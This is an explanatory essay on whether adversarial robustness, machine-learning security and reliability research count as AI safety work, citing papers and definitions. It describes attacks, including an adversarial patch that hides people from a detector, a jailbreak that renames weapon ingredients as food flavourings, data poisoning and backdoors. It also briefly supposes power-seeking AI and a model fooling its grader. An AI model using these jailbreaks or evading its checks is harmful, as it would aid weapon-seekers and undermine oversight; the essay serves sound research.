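# Do Adversarial Robustness, Machine Learning Security and Reliability Research Count as AI Safety Work?

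## What kinds of research are in dispute, and why does the count matter?

AI safety research aims to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, but the field's scope is unsettled. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, calls the term a "fuzzy catch-all" for a range of research problems. A broad definition includes any work that makes deployed AI behave as intended, while a narrow one includes only work aimed at catastrophic risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of mass casualties or a lasting loss of human control.

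A large body of ordinary computer science counts as AI safety under one definition but not the other. Thousands of researchers study how AI models (programs that learn their behaviour from data) fail when somebody tampers with them or when conditions change. Most publish on topics such as cameras, spam filters and speech recognition, while some publish on chatbots and biological weapons. Estimates of the size of the AI safety field depend heavily on how many of these people and papers they include.

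### Two papers under one label

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) of KU Leuven in Belgium describe a printed square, about 40 cm on a side, that hides the person holding it from an automated camera. They designed the pattern against YOLOv2, a popular program that draws boxes around the objects in a picture, without changing the program itself. Their software pasted the pattern onto photographs of pedestrians, read off the detector's confidence that an object was there, and changed the pattern's pixels slightly to lower that confidence. It repeated this many times. Extra terms in the calculation kept the colours printable and the pattern smooth, and the software randomly varied the pattern's rotation, size and brightness to prepare it for use in front of a real camera.

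The best pattern cut the share of people detected from 100% to about 26%. The starting figure is 100% by definition, because the people to be found were those the detector had already identified in the untouched photographs. A patch of random noise cut the figure only to 87%, so most of the effect came from the pattern rather than from covering part of the body. The printed version also seemed to work on live video, though the pattern did not work well against a detector of a different design.

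This line of work continues. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made a shirt and trousers out of printed fabric and aluminium film that fool detectors combining an ordinary camera with a thermal one. The clothes worked 99.6% of the time in simulation and 71.0% in the physical world. The researchers cite the security of systems such as self-driving cars as their motive.

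The other paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots. It describes a system that monitors conversations with Claude and blocks answers that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic already trains Claude to refuse such requests, but people keep finding wordings that get round the training. In one trick, attackers told the model to refer to chemical ingredients as food flavourings, so a filter that checked only the answer did not detect the problem. The new system checks the question and answer together. It screens every conversation by checking the model's internal calculations, which takes very little computing power, and sends only the suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate filter. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system,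 and none found a method that drew out fully detailed answers to all eight test questions.

Researchers classify both papers as adversarial robustness, and the label is fair because in each case somebody searches for an input that makes a trained system fail, and somebody else tries to build a system that resists such attacks. The papers differ in their threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. The Leuven attacker wants to get past a camera, has full knowledge of the detector and can change only what he carries. The attacker in the Anthropic paper wants instructions for a weapon, sees only the chatbot's replies and can change only the wording of the request.

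### Five lines of research

The cardboard patch is an adversarial example, an input that somebody has altered on purpose to make a model get it wrong. Research on adversarial examples covers both making such inputs and defending against them. Stickers on a road sign are the standard everyday example. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions stop signs that a vision model mistook for speed limit signs, and traces the idea back at least to 2004, when researchers showed that they could get junk mail past spam filters.

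Certified robustness uses proof instead of testing to show that no change within a stated limit can alter a model's output on a given input. In one common technique, randomised smoothing, the model classifies many copies of the same picture with random noise added, and the most frequent answer becomes the output. If that answer leads by a large enough margin, one can prove that a small change to the original picture would not alter the output. A bank that reads handwritten cheques by machine might use such a proof to show that no faint smudge can make the machine read a particular 1 as a 7. The proof would not cover larger smudges, and it would usually not cover the Leuven patch either, because the patch repaints part of the picture.

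A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help it was trained to refuse, and jailbreak defences are meant to stop such prompts from working. Vassilev and colleagues describe a very simple jailbreak in which the user draws a forbidden word out of keyboard characters, and a chatbot that would have refused the plain word answers the question. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across most harmful requests. Anthropic considers these the most likely to enable real harm, which makes sense because a person building a weapon has many questions. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced the company's first filter against universal jailbreaks. The prototype held up through thousands of hours of testing but refused too many harmless requests.

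Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on. If a company trains a person detector on pedestrians in daylight and a care home installs it in dim bedrooms, the detector may miss a resident under a blanket even though nobody has attacked it. A system with good OOD detection would flag the scene as unfamiliar and call a nurse, whereas an ordinary one would confidently report an empty room.

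Model security protects a model's training data, weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and outputs from tampering, copying and theft. One threat is data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data to change how the model behaves. A spam filter that keeps learning from incoming mail is an easy target, because spammers write some of that mail. Vassilev and colleagues date poisoning attacks on spam filters to 2008. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger, such as a small white square in the corner of a photograph. Stealing the weights is closer to burglary or espionage than to fooling a model.

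### Attackers and accidents

Work on adversarial examples, jailbreak defences and model security assumes an attacker, while out-of-distribution (OOD) detection mostly deals with accidents. Certified robustness grew out of efforts to defend against attackers, but its proofs cover any change to the input within a specified limit, whether the cause is sabotage or dust on a camera lens.

The distinction between deliberate attacks and accidental failures matters in practice. Thys and colleagues note that a detector never tested against attack may be fine for spotting falls among elderly people, where attacks are unlikely, but dangerous in a burglar alarm. Researchers also use the distinction to classify work, though in different ways. CSET includes both kinds of failure under robustness, and robustness under AI safety. Vassilev and colleagues exclude accidental failures from their subject. *AI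 Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from intentional harm.

Applied strictly, that last rule would count the Anthropic paper, which is about weapons of mass destruction, as security rather than safety, while still counting a paper on detecting unfamiliar bedrooms as safety. This is an odd result for anyone concerned about catastrophe. The rule is reasonable as engineering vocabulary, but it does not track how bad the harm would be.

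### Two routes to catastrophe

Arguments about catastrophic risk from AI generally take one of two forms. The first concerns misuse, in which people who want to do great harm get help from an AI system that they could not easily have got elsewhere. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, gives new biological weapons and sophisticated cyberattacks as its main examples.

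The other route is misaligned AI, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* sets out the argument in steps. Developers will probably build advanced systems with long-term goals. Such systems may be inclined to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal, and they might succeed in permanently taking it from humans. People may build them without enough safeguards, even knowing the risk. The last step is that work on the problem is tractable and neglected, so the case for working on it depends partly on how many people already do.

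Misalignment is also hard to classify as either an attack or an accident. From the developer's point of view it is an accident, because no human intends the harm. But a system that looks for ways around its overseers' checks would behave much like an attacker, and defenders would need some of the same tools.

The chatbot paper directly addresses the misuse route, since its filter blocks a would-be poisoner's request for help. The cardboard patch has no comparable place on either route, since its attacker is a burglar, but there is an argument that it is indirectly relevant to misalignment. Developers often use one model to grade another during training. If a meaningless pattern can fool a person detector, a meaningless answer might fool the grader and teach the model being trained to produce more answers like it. Whether a large part of the robustness literature has any bearing on catastrophe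 depends on how well this analogy holds.

### What a size estimate is for

Estimates of the field's size measure papers, people or money. Bibliometric estimates count papers. CSET, for example, grouped scientific papers into clusters based on their citations to one another, then picked out the clusters related to robustness, interpretability (understanding how models work internally) and reward learning (teaching models what people want). It used these clusters to see how fast each area was growing, which countries were active and which papers had been influential. Including many areas in a bibliometric estimate does little harm, as long as the reader can see them separately.

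Headcounts usually add up the staff at a list of organisations, often in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two people working half their time count as one. Spending estimates add up grants and budgets, which is hard when a company does not separate its safety spending from the rest.

People often use headcounts to judge whether a problem is neglected. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 analysis that found 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, but suspects this is an undercount because the analysis covered only organisations that call their work AI safety. Its own guess is "a few thousand". It compares this with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization, and concludes that each additional person working on AI risk can make a bigger difference.

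The reasoning relies on diminishing returns. The first people into a field take up the most promising problems, leaving less for later arrivals to do. A common simplification is that total progress grows with the logarithm of the number of workers, *N*, so one more worker adds an amount proportional to 1/*N*. If *N* is 1,100, and an estimator then decides that another 2,200 robustness researchers belong in the field, the estimated value of the next recruit falls to a third of what it was, even though only the definition has changed.

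That fall is justified only if the 2,200 do work that the next recruit would otherwise have done. Specialists in jailbreak defences plainly leave the next recruit fewer open problems in stopping chatbots from helping with pathogens, but specialists in adversarial clothing do not.

The comparison with other causes also makes AI safety look more neglected than a like-for-like comparison would. The figure for the World Health Organization covers all its employees, whether they work on pandemics, tobacco or accounts, while the figure of 1,100 covers only people in organisations devoted to the gravest risks from AI. AI safety may well be neglected even so, but the gap is partly due to this difference in definitions.

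Journalists use headcounts in a similar way. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column, suggests that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, and treats this as cause for alarm. But the column's list of harms includes ordinary errors and damage to users' mental health. If those are the harms at issue, people who make models more reliable are working on them too, and many of them should be included in the count.

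### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about whether robustness research is AI safety tend to mix up whether the work is useful, whether it bears on catastrophic risk, and whether an estimator should count it.

Usefulness is the easiest to show, but it does the least to settle whether research counts as AI safety work. Vassilev and colleagues report that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, by people who wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. Research that stops this saves public money but has no evident bearing on mass casualties. The chatbot paper is meant to prevent a catastrophe, so showing that it is useful is nearly the same as showing that it bears on catastrophe. More of that work is plainly needed. The *AI Security Leaderboard*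 (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that multiple frontier models still miss a minimal standard of protection against readily accessible jailbreaks in weapons and cyberattack work.

Whether work bears on catastrophic risk does not settle the third question either. Vaccine developers reduce the harm that an AI-assisted biological attack could do, and nobody counts them as AI safety researchers. Conversely, an estimator measuring effort should count failed projects as well as successful ones, and this literature contains many failures. Vassilev and colleagues note the field's history of publishing defences that stronger attacks later broke. An estimator may also count the same people twice. Everyone who wrote the chatbot paper works at Anthropic, so a headcount that includes the company's safety staff may already include them, and a separate line for "jailbreak defence" could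 count them again.

The answer to the third question therefore depends on what the estimate is for. Someone who wants to know how many people could help make a hospital's AI reliable should count the camera researchers. Someone deciding whether to move into work on AI-enabled biological weapons should count the chatbot team and leave out the clothing paper, whatever its quality.

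## Who already counts robustness and security as AI safety, and who leaves them out?

An estimator could use an existing definition of AI safety from a research agenda, funder or database. Most of these definitions include work on systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. They differ on whether to include work on systems that fail because somebody attacked them, and this disagreement dates back to the lists of problems that first defined the field.

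### How robustness came under the name of safety

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is one of the earliest of these lists, and later authors still start from it. It covers accidents, meaning unintended harm caused by poor design. Its running example is an imaginary office-cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer, or disable its own vision so that it finds no mess to clean. While learning by trial and error, the robot might also put a wet mop into an electrical socket.

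The list also included distributional shift, a difference between the conditions in which a system learned and those in which it works. A robot trained to clean factory floors might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap. Amodei and colleagues wanted systems in new conditions to usually perform well, and to recognize when they were performing badly so that they could act cautiously or ask a person. Speech recognition systems were far from meeting these goals, as those trained on clean recordings got noisy ones wrong while remaining highly confident.

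Amodei and colleagues wrote little about attackers in the paper. Near the end, they list security among several "related problems", next to privacy and fairness. They also separate security, where a criminal attacks somebody else's system, from abuse, where a criminal uses a system to attack other people. Neither is one of the five problems that the paper calls AI safety. The Leuven patch would fall under security, and Anthropic's weapons filter would fall under abuse, or under both, since it has to withstand jailbreaks.

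Amodei and colleagues made this choice for practical reasons. Public discussion of AI accidents had focused on superintelligent machines with the wrong goals, and they thought researchers could make progress without such scenarios. They expected ordinary accidents to become more serious as systems gained autonomy, because a program that only makes recommendations can do limited harm, while people may be unable to correct one that runs an industrial process. They therefore included distributional shift in AI safety on the assumption that its everyday and disastrous forms are the same problem at different scales. This assumption was reasonable in 2016, but the paper did not test it.

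Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, soon included attackers among AI safety problems. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small, game-like worlds for testing software agents that learn from rewards. Each world has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score for how well it does what the designers want. The researchers call it a specification problem when the reward and the score differ, because the agent is then pursuing the wrong goal. If the two match, the agent has the right goal but may still fail to achieve it, which they call a robustness problem. They count both distributional shift and adversaries as robustness problems. In 2018 DeepMind's safety team added a third category, assurance, for monitoring and controlling systems in operation. CSET organised its introductory series on AI safety around the same three categories.

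This scheme includes attackers because an attack, like an unfamiliar room, can make a system with a correct goal behave incorrectly. But it sorts failures by cause, regardless of severity. A fooled burglar alarm and a sabotaged power grid count equally as robustness problems, so an estimator cannot use the scheme to identify which robustness papers relate to catastrophe.

The fullest case for inclusion came from Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, where ML stands for machine learning. Two of the four authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, had also worked on *Concrete Problems*. They defined safety research as work to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks", the latter being rare events with extreme effects. Under that definition they brought in nearly everything now in dispute,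 and gave a separate reason for each part:

- **Adversarial robustness.** A detector of intruders or malicious software is useless if intruders can get past it. The same weakness could let an AI system fool the model that grades it during training.
- **Anomaly detection, which includes OOD detection.** Operators of dangerous systems need early warning of trouble. People who misuse AI also have reason to try methods that nobody has seen before, and a good detector might flag them.
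- **Backdoors.** A hidden trigger could set an AI agent on a destructive course of action. Because developers build many models on top of a few, one corrupted model could pass its backdoor to others.
- **Cybersecurity.** AI runs on ordinary software, which attackers can break into, and some models may be too dangerous to let out of secure computers.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare these protections to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes that another slice may cover. A system with good goals could still misread an extreme event, and criminals could still take over the computer it runs on. The argument is reasonable, but almost any improvement in reliability could count as AI safety work under it, since almost any could serve as another slice.

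*Unsolved Problems* also criticizes existing robustness research, much of which considered only attackers who make very small changes to an input. Real attackers are not restricted in this way. Someone who writes malicious software, for example, does not need to make it look almost identical to a particular harmless program. The paper's reasons therefore apply best to the research its authors hoped to see, and an estimator cannot assume that they apply to every paper with "robust" in the title.

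### The rules in use

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds research, took up much of this agenda but excluded defence against attackers. In February 2023 it invited applications to a programme called *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). The programme's synopsis opens almost word for word like the abstract of *Unsolved Problems*, and NSF sought systems that withstand extreme events and ways to monitor them for anomalies. The full call for proposals lists safe performance in unfamiliar settings and reliability under human error among the qualities of a safe system, but it excludes "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries", a clause that Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) quote in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*. Teams could therefore apply to work on OOD detection but not on adversarial patches. NSF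 announced $10.9 million for research under the programme.

The exclusion is weak evidence that anyone at NSF thought attacks irrelevant to safety. Qi and colleagues point out that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, was already funding defences against adversarial attacks through a separate programme. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risks from AI, helped to pay for the NSF programme. Its own 2025 call for technical safety proposals listed adversarial machine learning, including jailbreaks and backdoors, as one of the main headings. Funders set a programme's scope partly according to what others already fund, so an estimator should be careful about treating that scope as a definition of the field.

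The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a CSET project that tracks research trends, needed a definition of AI safety research that it could use to sort very large numbers of papers. It counts research on making AI systems do their intended jobs in real-world conditions with few harmful side effects. The definition explicitly covers malicious inputs, distribution shift and corrupted data, along with explainability, bias and alignment with human values. CSET staff applied it to a sample of articles by hand, and the project then built a classifier that imitates such judgements to sort the rest.

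Some of ETO's exclusions are surprising. It leaves out most research on privacy-preserving machine learning, so a method for hiding patients' records in a training set would usually not count. It also leaves out the use of AI to detect break-ins to computer networks, which Hendrycks and colleagues include. It excludes research agendas too, so *Concrete Problems* and *Unsolved Problems* would probably not count, though they did much to establish robustness as a safety topic. These choices are sensible for a database because they keep the focus on how deployed systems behave. But research doesn't have to concern catastrophe to qualify. ETO calls its definition "broad by design" and warns readers with longer-term concerns that its figures may describe a different body of research from the one they have in mind.

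*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also includes robustness and security, but sets a limit on the kind of AI. It came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, and its planning committee included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dawn Song. The contributors describe a robust system as one that goes on behaving as intended when it meets unfamiliar inputs or inputs designed to make it fail. Their priorities include:

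- training models on attacks, so that they resist jailbreaks;
- making models whose weights are public harder to tamper with, since a small amount of further training on harmful data can often undo the safeguards;
- preventing rivals or criminals from copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers;
- testing systems against both attackers and unprecedented events.

The document focuses mainly on general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide range of tasks, and leaves out policy research. That focus would exclude most work on person detectors, spam filters and software that reads handwritten cheques, but keep work on chatbots and AI agents. This test is cruder than asking what a researcher hopes to prevent, but someone making an estimate can apply it by checking which model a paper studies.

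The table compares the boundaries on the points in dispute.

| Source | Attacks through inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | Tampering and theft | What sets the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Related problem | Included | Related problem | Accidents from poor design |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Included | Included | Included | Benefit to society, with emphasis on long-term and extreme risks |
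| NSF | Out of scope | Included | Out of scope | Safety without adversaries |
| ETO | Included | Included | Not listed; most privacy work is out | Deployed systems working as intended |
| *The Singapore Consensus* | Included | Included | Included | Technical work, mainly on general-purpose AI |

Work on unfamiliar inputs is the only kind that every source in the table includes. This is a problem for anyone counting research on catastrophic risk, because much of this work deals with everyday faults such as blurred photographs and noisy speech. Jailbreak defences are much more directly connected to weapons of mass destruction, but NSF's rule excludes them.

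### Safety and security as separate jobs

The split between accidents and attacks is much older than AI. Qi and colleagues trace it through industries such as aviation, where safety staff enforce maintenance standards and operating procedures, while security staff screen passengers and secure cockpit doors. In general, safety means preventing a system from harming the world, and security means protecting the system from people who want to damage or exploit it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same division in its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, which lists safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST advises developers to learn about safety from fields such as transport and healthcare and, as Qi and colleagues note, recommends its own cybersecurity guidance for security.

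The two traditions also measure success differently. Suppose that *L*(*θ*, *x*) is the loss, a number that says how badly a model with settings *θ* handles an input *x*. Safety work often tries to make the average loss as small as possible over the inputs that the model is likely to meet:

min over *θ* of the average of *L*(*θ*, *x*).

Security work assumes an opponent who can alter each input by some amount *δ*, within a stated limit, and who will choose whatever alteration does the most damage. The aim is then to keep the loss small even after the opponent has chosen:

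min over *θ* of the average of [max over *δ* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*)].

A fault that occurs by chance once in a million uses hardly affects the first quantity, but it may dominate the second, because an attacker who finds it can trigger it every time. Security researchers therefore tend to regard a defence as broken once a single adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of that defence, gets past it, while safety engineers may accept a measure that prevents most accidents. The goals can also conflict. Adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked inputs, often makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and Qi and colleagues note that this can make it less safe to use.

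Qi and colleagues put robustness to distributional shift under safety, along with calibration, which means matching a model's confidence in its answers to how often they are right. Their security category includes adversarial examples, jailbreaks, data poisoning, backdoors and attacks that extract private training data. Certified robustness falls mainly under security because its proofs concern the worst permitted change. An estimator who counted only the safety category would exclude the weapons filter, just as a strict rule about intentions does.

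Qi and colleagues object to treating the two traditions as substitutes, but they do not recommend such a count. Jailbreaks illustrate their objection. From a security point of view, a broken safeguard is a failure in itself, though some critics dismiss jailbreaks because the bomb-making instructions they extract are naive and impractical. Learning to protect safeguards now is also useful preparation for models whose instructions would work. Preventing the harm from a successful jailbreak is a safety goal because that harm falls on the outside world, and protecting the model's safeguard is a security task because the safeguard is the attacker's target.

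Policymakers may also think "AI safety" excludes attacks, while the researchers advising them use the term to include attacks. Qi and colleagues give a precedent from nuclear diplomacy. Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and Russian likewise uses *bezopasnost* for both. American officials needed to keep the two apart, because sharing security techniques could expose weaknesses in their own systems.

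Institutional names are an even less reliable guide. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and not on bias or freedom of speech. "Security" here is close to national security, so it covers a chatbot that helps to make a pathogen even if nobody has attacked the chatbot. In Qi and colleagues' work, security means protecting the AI system. An estimator who sorted organisations by name would therefore have removed the institute from AI safety just as it turned further towards catastrophic misuse. DeepMind's paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, announced in Google (2025), uses both words in its title. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as humans at most mental work.

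### Has AI safety always included this work?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue against the narrow definition of AI safety, which ties it to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster). They say this definition excludes researchers who work on safety for other reasons, misleads the public about the field, and may turn people who doubt the gravest predictions against safety measures in general. They see AI safety as a continuation of the engineering that made aircraft, medicines and nuclear power stations safer.

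Their evidence is a systematic review, a literature survey that follows a fixed search procedure. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, Web of Science and Scopus, for papers that combined a term for AI with a word beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". Further search terms covered stages in a system's life, from design to removal. They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following citations from 11 influential works, including *Concrete Problems*. They then removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, which left 383, or about one in seven.

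The review sorts these papers by the kind of risk they address. The largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as mislabelled training data and corrupted images. The next largest groups are, in order, lack of monitoring, badly specified systems, lack of control, unsafe exploration, adversarial attacks and changing conditions. The smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, includes the papers that discuss existential risk directly.

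These figures show that a substantial peer-reviewed literature presents itself as safety research while dealing with everyday failures, but they are much weaker evidence of how the whole field divides. A search for "robust" is bound to find robustness papers, and the word has been common in statistics for decades. Requiring a safety motive removes some of them, but this filter depends on the reviewers' judgement and on how authors introduced their work. The search also ended in November 2023 and mostly left out preprints, company research and online forums, where much of the work on catastrophic risk appears. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps. They report growing numbers of papers since 2016, the year of *Concrete Problems*, while the claim to older roots rests on the resemblance to other branches of engineering.

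Counting papers by motive is also difficult, because a researcher who worries about catastrophe can write a paper that looks like ordinary reliability engineering. For the noise-and-outlier group, the review gives two influential examples, a method for detecting OOD inputs and a test of how well image classifiers cope with corrupted pictures. Hendrycks was an author of both, and he later argued for such work in *Unsolved Problems* with long-term risks in mind.

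The objection to Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's broad use of "AI safety" is that the term no longer picks out work on catastrophic risk. The question came up in Washington when NIST set up its AI Safety Institute. Qi and colleagues describe a panel at which some speakers worried about expanding the meaning of AI safety, while others answered that the institute could not meet its safety goals without a wider scope. Both sides had a point. A regulator with a narrow remit might overlook a faulty medical system, but someone using a broad definition to estimate how much safety research exists might mostly count papers about noisy data and similar faults.

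Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh answer that everyday and long-term problems share vocabulary and technical challenges, so separating them oversimplifies the research. If the same methods prevent both small and large failures, a broad count is much less misleading. But shared vocabulary is weak evidence that they do. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) describes distribution shift as "inherently linked to AI safety", yet criticises earlier studies for treating the link as an informal analogy without working out how the definitions relate. For adversarial examples, researchers can check the analogy against the results of more than a decade of attacks and failed defences.

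## Does a decade of work on adversarial examples bear on catastrophic risk?

Most research on adversarial examples concerns image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. A classifier that mistakes a photograph of a frog for a deer harms nobody, so the research bears on catastrophic risk only if its findings hold for other kinds of model or its methods help make more dangerous systems safe.

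### Why small changes fool a classifier

The field's standard test is CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs of ten kinds of things, including cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Researchers usually scale these numbers to between 0 and 1.

Imagine a very simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total, or score, is above zero. An attacker may change each number by at most *ε*. To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker lowers every number that has a positive weight and raises every number that has a negative one. All the changes then work in the same direction, and the score falls by

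*ε* × (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|),

where |*w*| is the size of a weight, ignoring its sign. The usual limit is *ε* = 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale of 255, which is hard to see. If the average size of a weight is 0.01, the score falls by 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01, or about 0.96. A picture that scored a fairly comfortable 0.5 for "cat" now scores −0.46.

Each colour value contributes only about 0.0003 to this fall, but there are thousands of them. Random noise of the same strength moves the score far less because its effects mostly cancel out. If all the weights are the same size, the noise typically moves the score by about 0.017, or 55 times less. A classifier can therefore label a grainy photograph correctly and still mislabel one that looks unaltered.

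Real image classifiers are neural networks, whose scores are not simple sums. But *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, proposed that these networks are close to linear around any picture, because designers choose components that make them easy to train. An attacker can then replace the weights with the gradient, the rate at which the network's error grows as each colour value rises. The paper's "fast gradient sign method" moves every value by *ε* in whichever direction increases the error, all in a single step. In one test, the network got 89.4% of the altered pictures wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

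The sum above shows how tiny changes can add up, but it is not a full account of what happens in a neural network. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later examined how a network's output changes on the way from a picture to its altered version. The path crossed many separate linear pieces, more than a path in a random direction did, so the network was not behaving linearly over that distance.

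Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli offer a geometric explanation of adversarial examples in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026). They studied the set of all possible images that a network labels "cat" with more than 90% confidence, many of which look like noise to a person. By their measure, this set extends in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, whereas natural photographs of one kind of thing vary in only about 20. A set that fills nearly the whole space passes close to every point in it, so every picture of a dog has a "cat" image nearby. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were harder to fool.

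Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a warm-up problem for aligning AI with human intentions. They suggest that if a decade of work could not get networks to classify ten kinds of object as people do, getting AI to behave well across all possible texts and images may be harder still. This is a reasonable warning but a weaker reason to count image research as alignment work, because the study does not test whether correcting a model's perception would change what an AI system tries to do.

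### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training is the field's most successful practical defence. It applies the min-max formula for security from the previous section. The "max" is the most damaging change an attacker can make to a picture, here at most 8/255 per colour value, and the "min" is the choice of network weights that keeps the resulting error as small as possible. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical version of the procedure:

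1. Take a batch of training pictures and add a small random change to each.
2. Calculate the gradient, and move every colour value by 2/255 in the direction that increases the error.
3. If any value is now more than 8/255 from where it started, bring it back to that limit.
4. Carry out steps 2 and 3 ten times in all.
5. Adjust the network's weights to reduce its error on the attacked pictures, and start again with a new batch.

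Steps 1 to 4 approximate the "max" in the formula, and step 5 works on the "min". The ten small moves find a bad change to the picture but not necessarily the worst one, so the training doesn't guarantee that the network is robust. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that each round of this training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary round.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tracks how well such defences work. Its attacker has full access to the network, can change each colour value by up to 8/255, and succeeds if the network gives any wrong answer. Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the network still gets right after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and any stronger attack that researchers have reported. The table gives the undefended model and the best published model for selected years.

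| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.78% | 0% |
| Best of 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best of 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Best of 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Best of 2024, and the record in April 2026 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Bartoldson and colleagues hold the record with a network trained on 300 million synthetic images that still fails on more than a quarter of the test. The record rose by 22 percentage points between 2018 and 2020, but by only 8 points in the next four years. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench is only 42.66%.

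Even the best networks remain well short of people on attacked pictures, and larger networks and more data would probably not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance with current methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024, though a better training method could make that estimate obsolete. In a small study, people also scored only about 90%, because roughly one picture in ten had changed so much that its original label no longer fitted. A perfect score on this test is therefore impossible.

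Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on ordinary pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with undefended ones of the same or a similar design, and found an average loss of 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points on unaltered pictures, depending on the test. Resistance to tiny changes does not always help with everyday problems such as fog either. In a demonstration by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues in the software guide to the *RobustBench* leaderboard, an ordinary model got 74.4% of heavily fogged pictures right, while three adversarially trained ones got between 22.0% and 38.8%. Fog is an unusually bad case, and adversarial training does help on average across different kinds of corruption. But a model that is robust in this technical sense is not necessarily the safer choice for a camera that has to work in bad weather.

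### Defences that failed

Adversarial training stands out because most rival defences failed. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later researchers showed to be ineffective. Breaking a single defence is so routine that it rarely merits its own paper, so attackers publish in batches. By the same count, Carlini and Wagner broke ten in 2017, Athalye and colleagues eight in 2018, and Tramèr and colleagues thirteen in 2020. The last batch is the most discouraging, because it included several defences that their inventors had already tested with adaptive attacks.

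The most common mistake results from gradient masking, also called obfuscated gradients. Suppose a defence rounds off every colour value before classifying the picture. A very small change now usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and a standard attack has no direction to follow. The attack fails and the inventor reports high robustness, although the pictures that fool the network still exist. An attacker who knows about the rounding can find them by replacing it with a smooth approximation and calculating a useful gradient from that.

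RobustBench reports that one defence from 2020 kept 18.50% accuracy under the standard attacks but 7.40% under stronger ones, and that another, from 2021, fell from 71.28% to 64.20%. Four published defences have a robust accuracy below 2%, barely better than no defence. To limit overestimates of robustness, RobustBench generally accepts only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and do not run an optimisation process for each picture. Methods that come with a proof are exempt.

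The difference between a standard attack and an adaptive one can still mislead even specialists. Bunzel names a model with a robust accuracy of 75.28% as the most robust on CIFAR-10, but that is its score under AutoAttack, a standard attack. An adaptive attack, suited to the model's design, lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the record holder.

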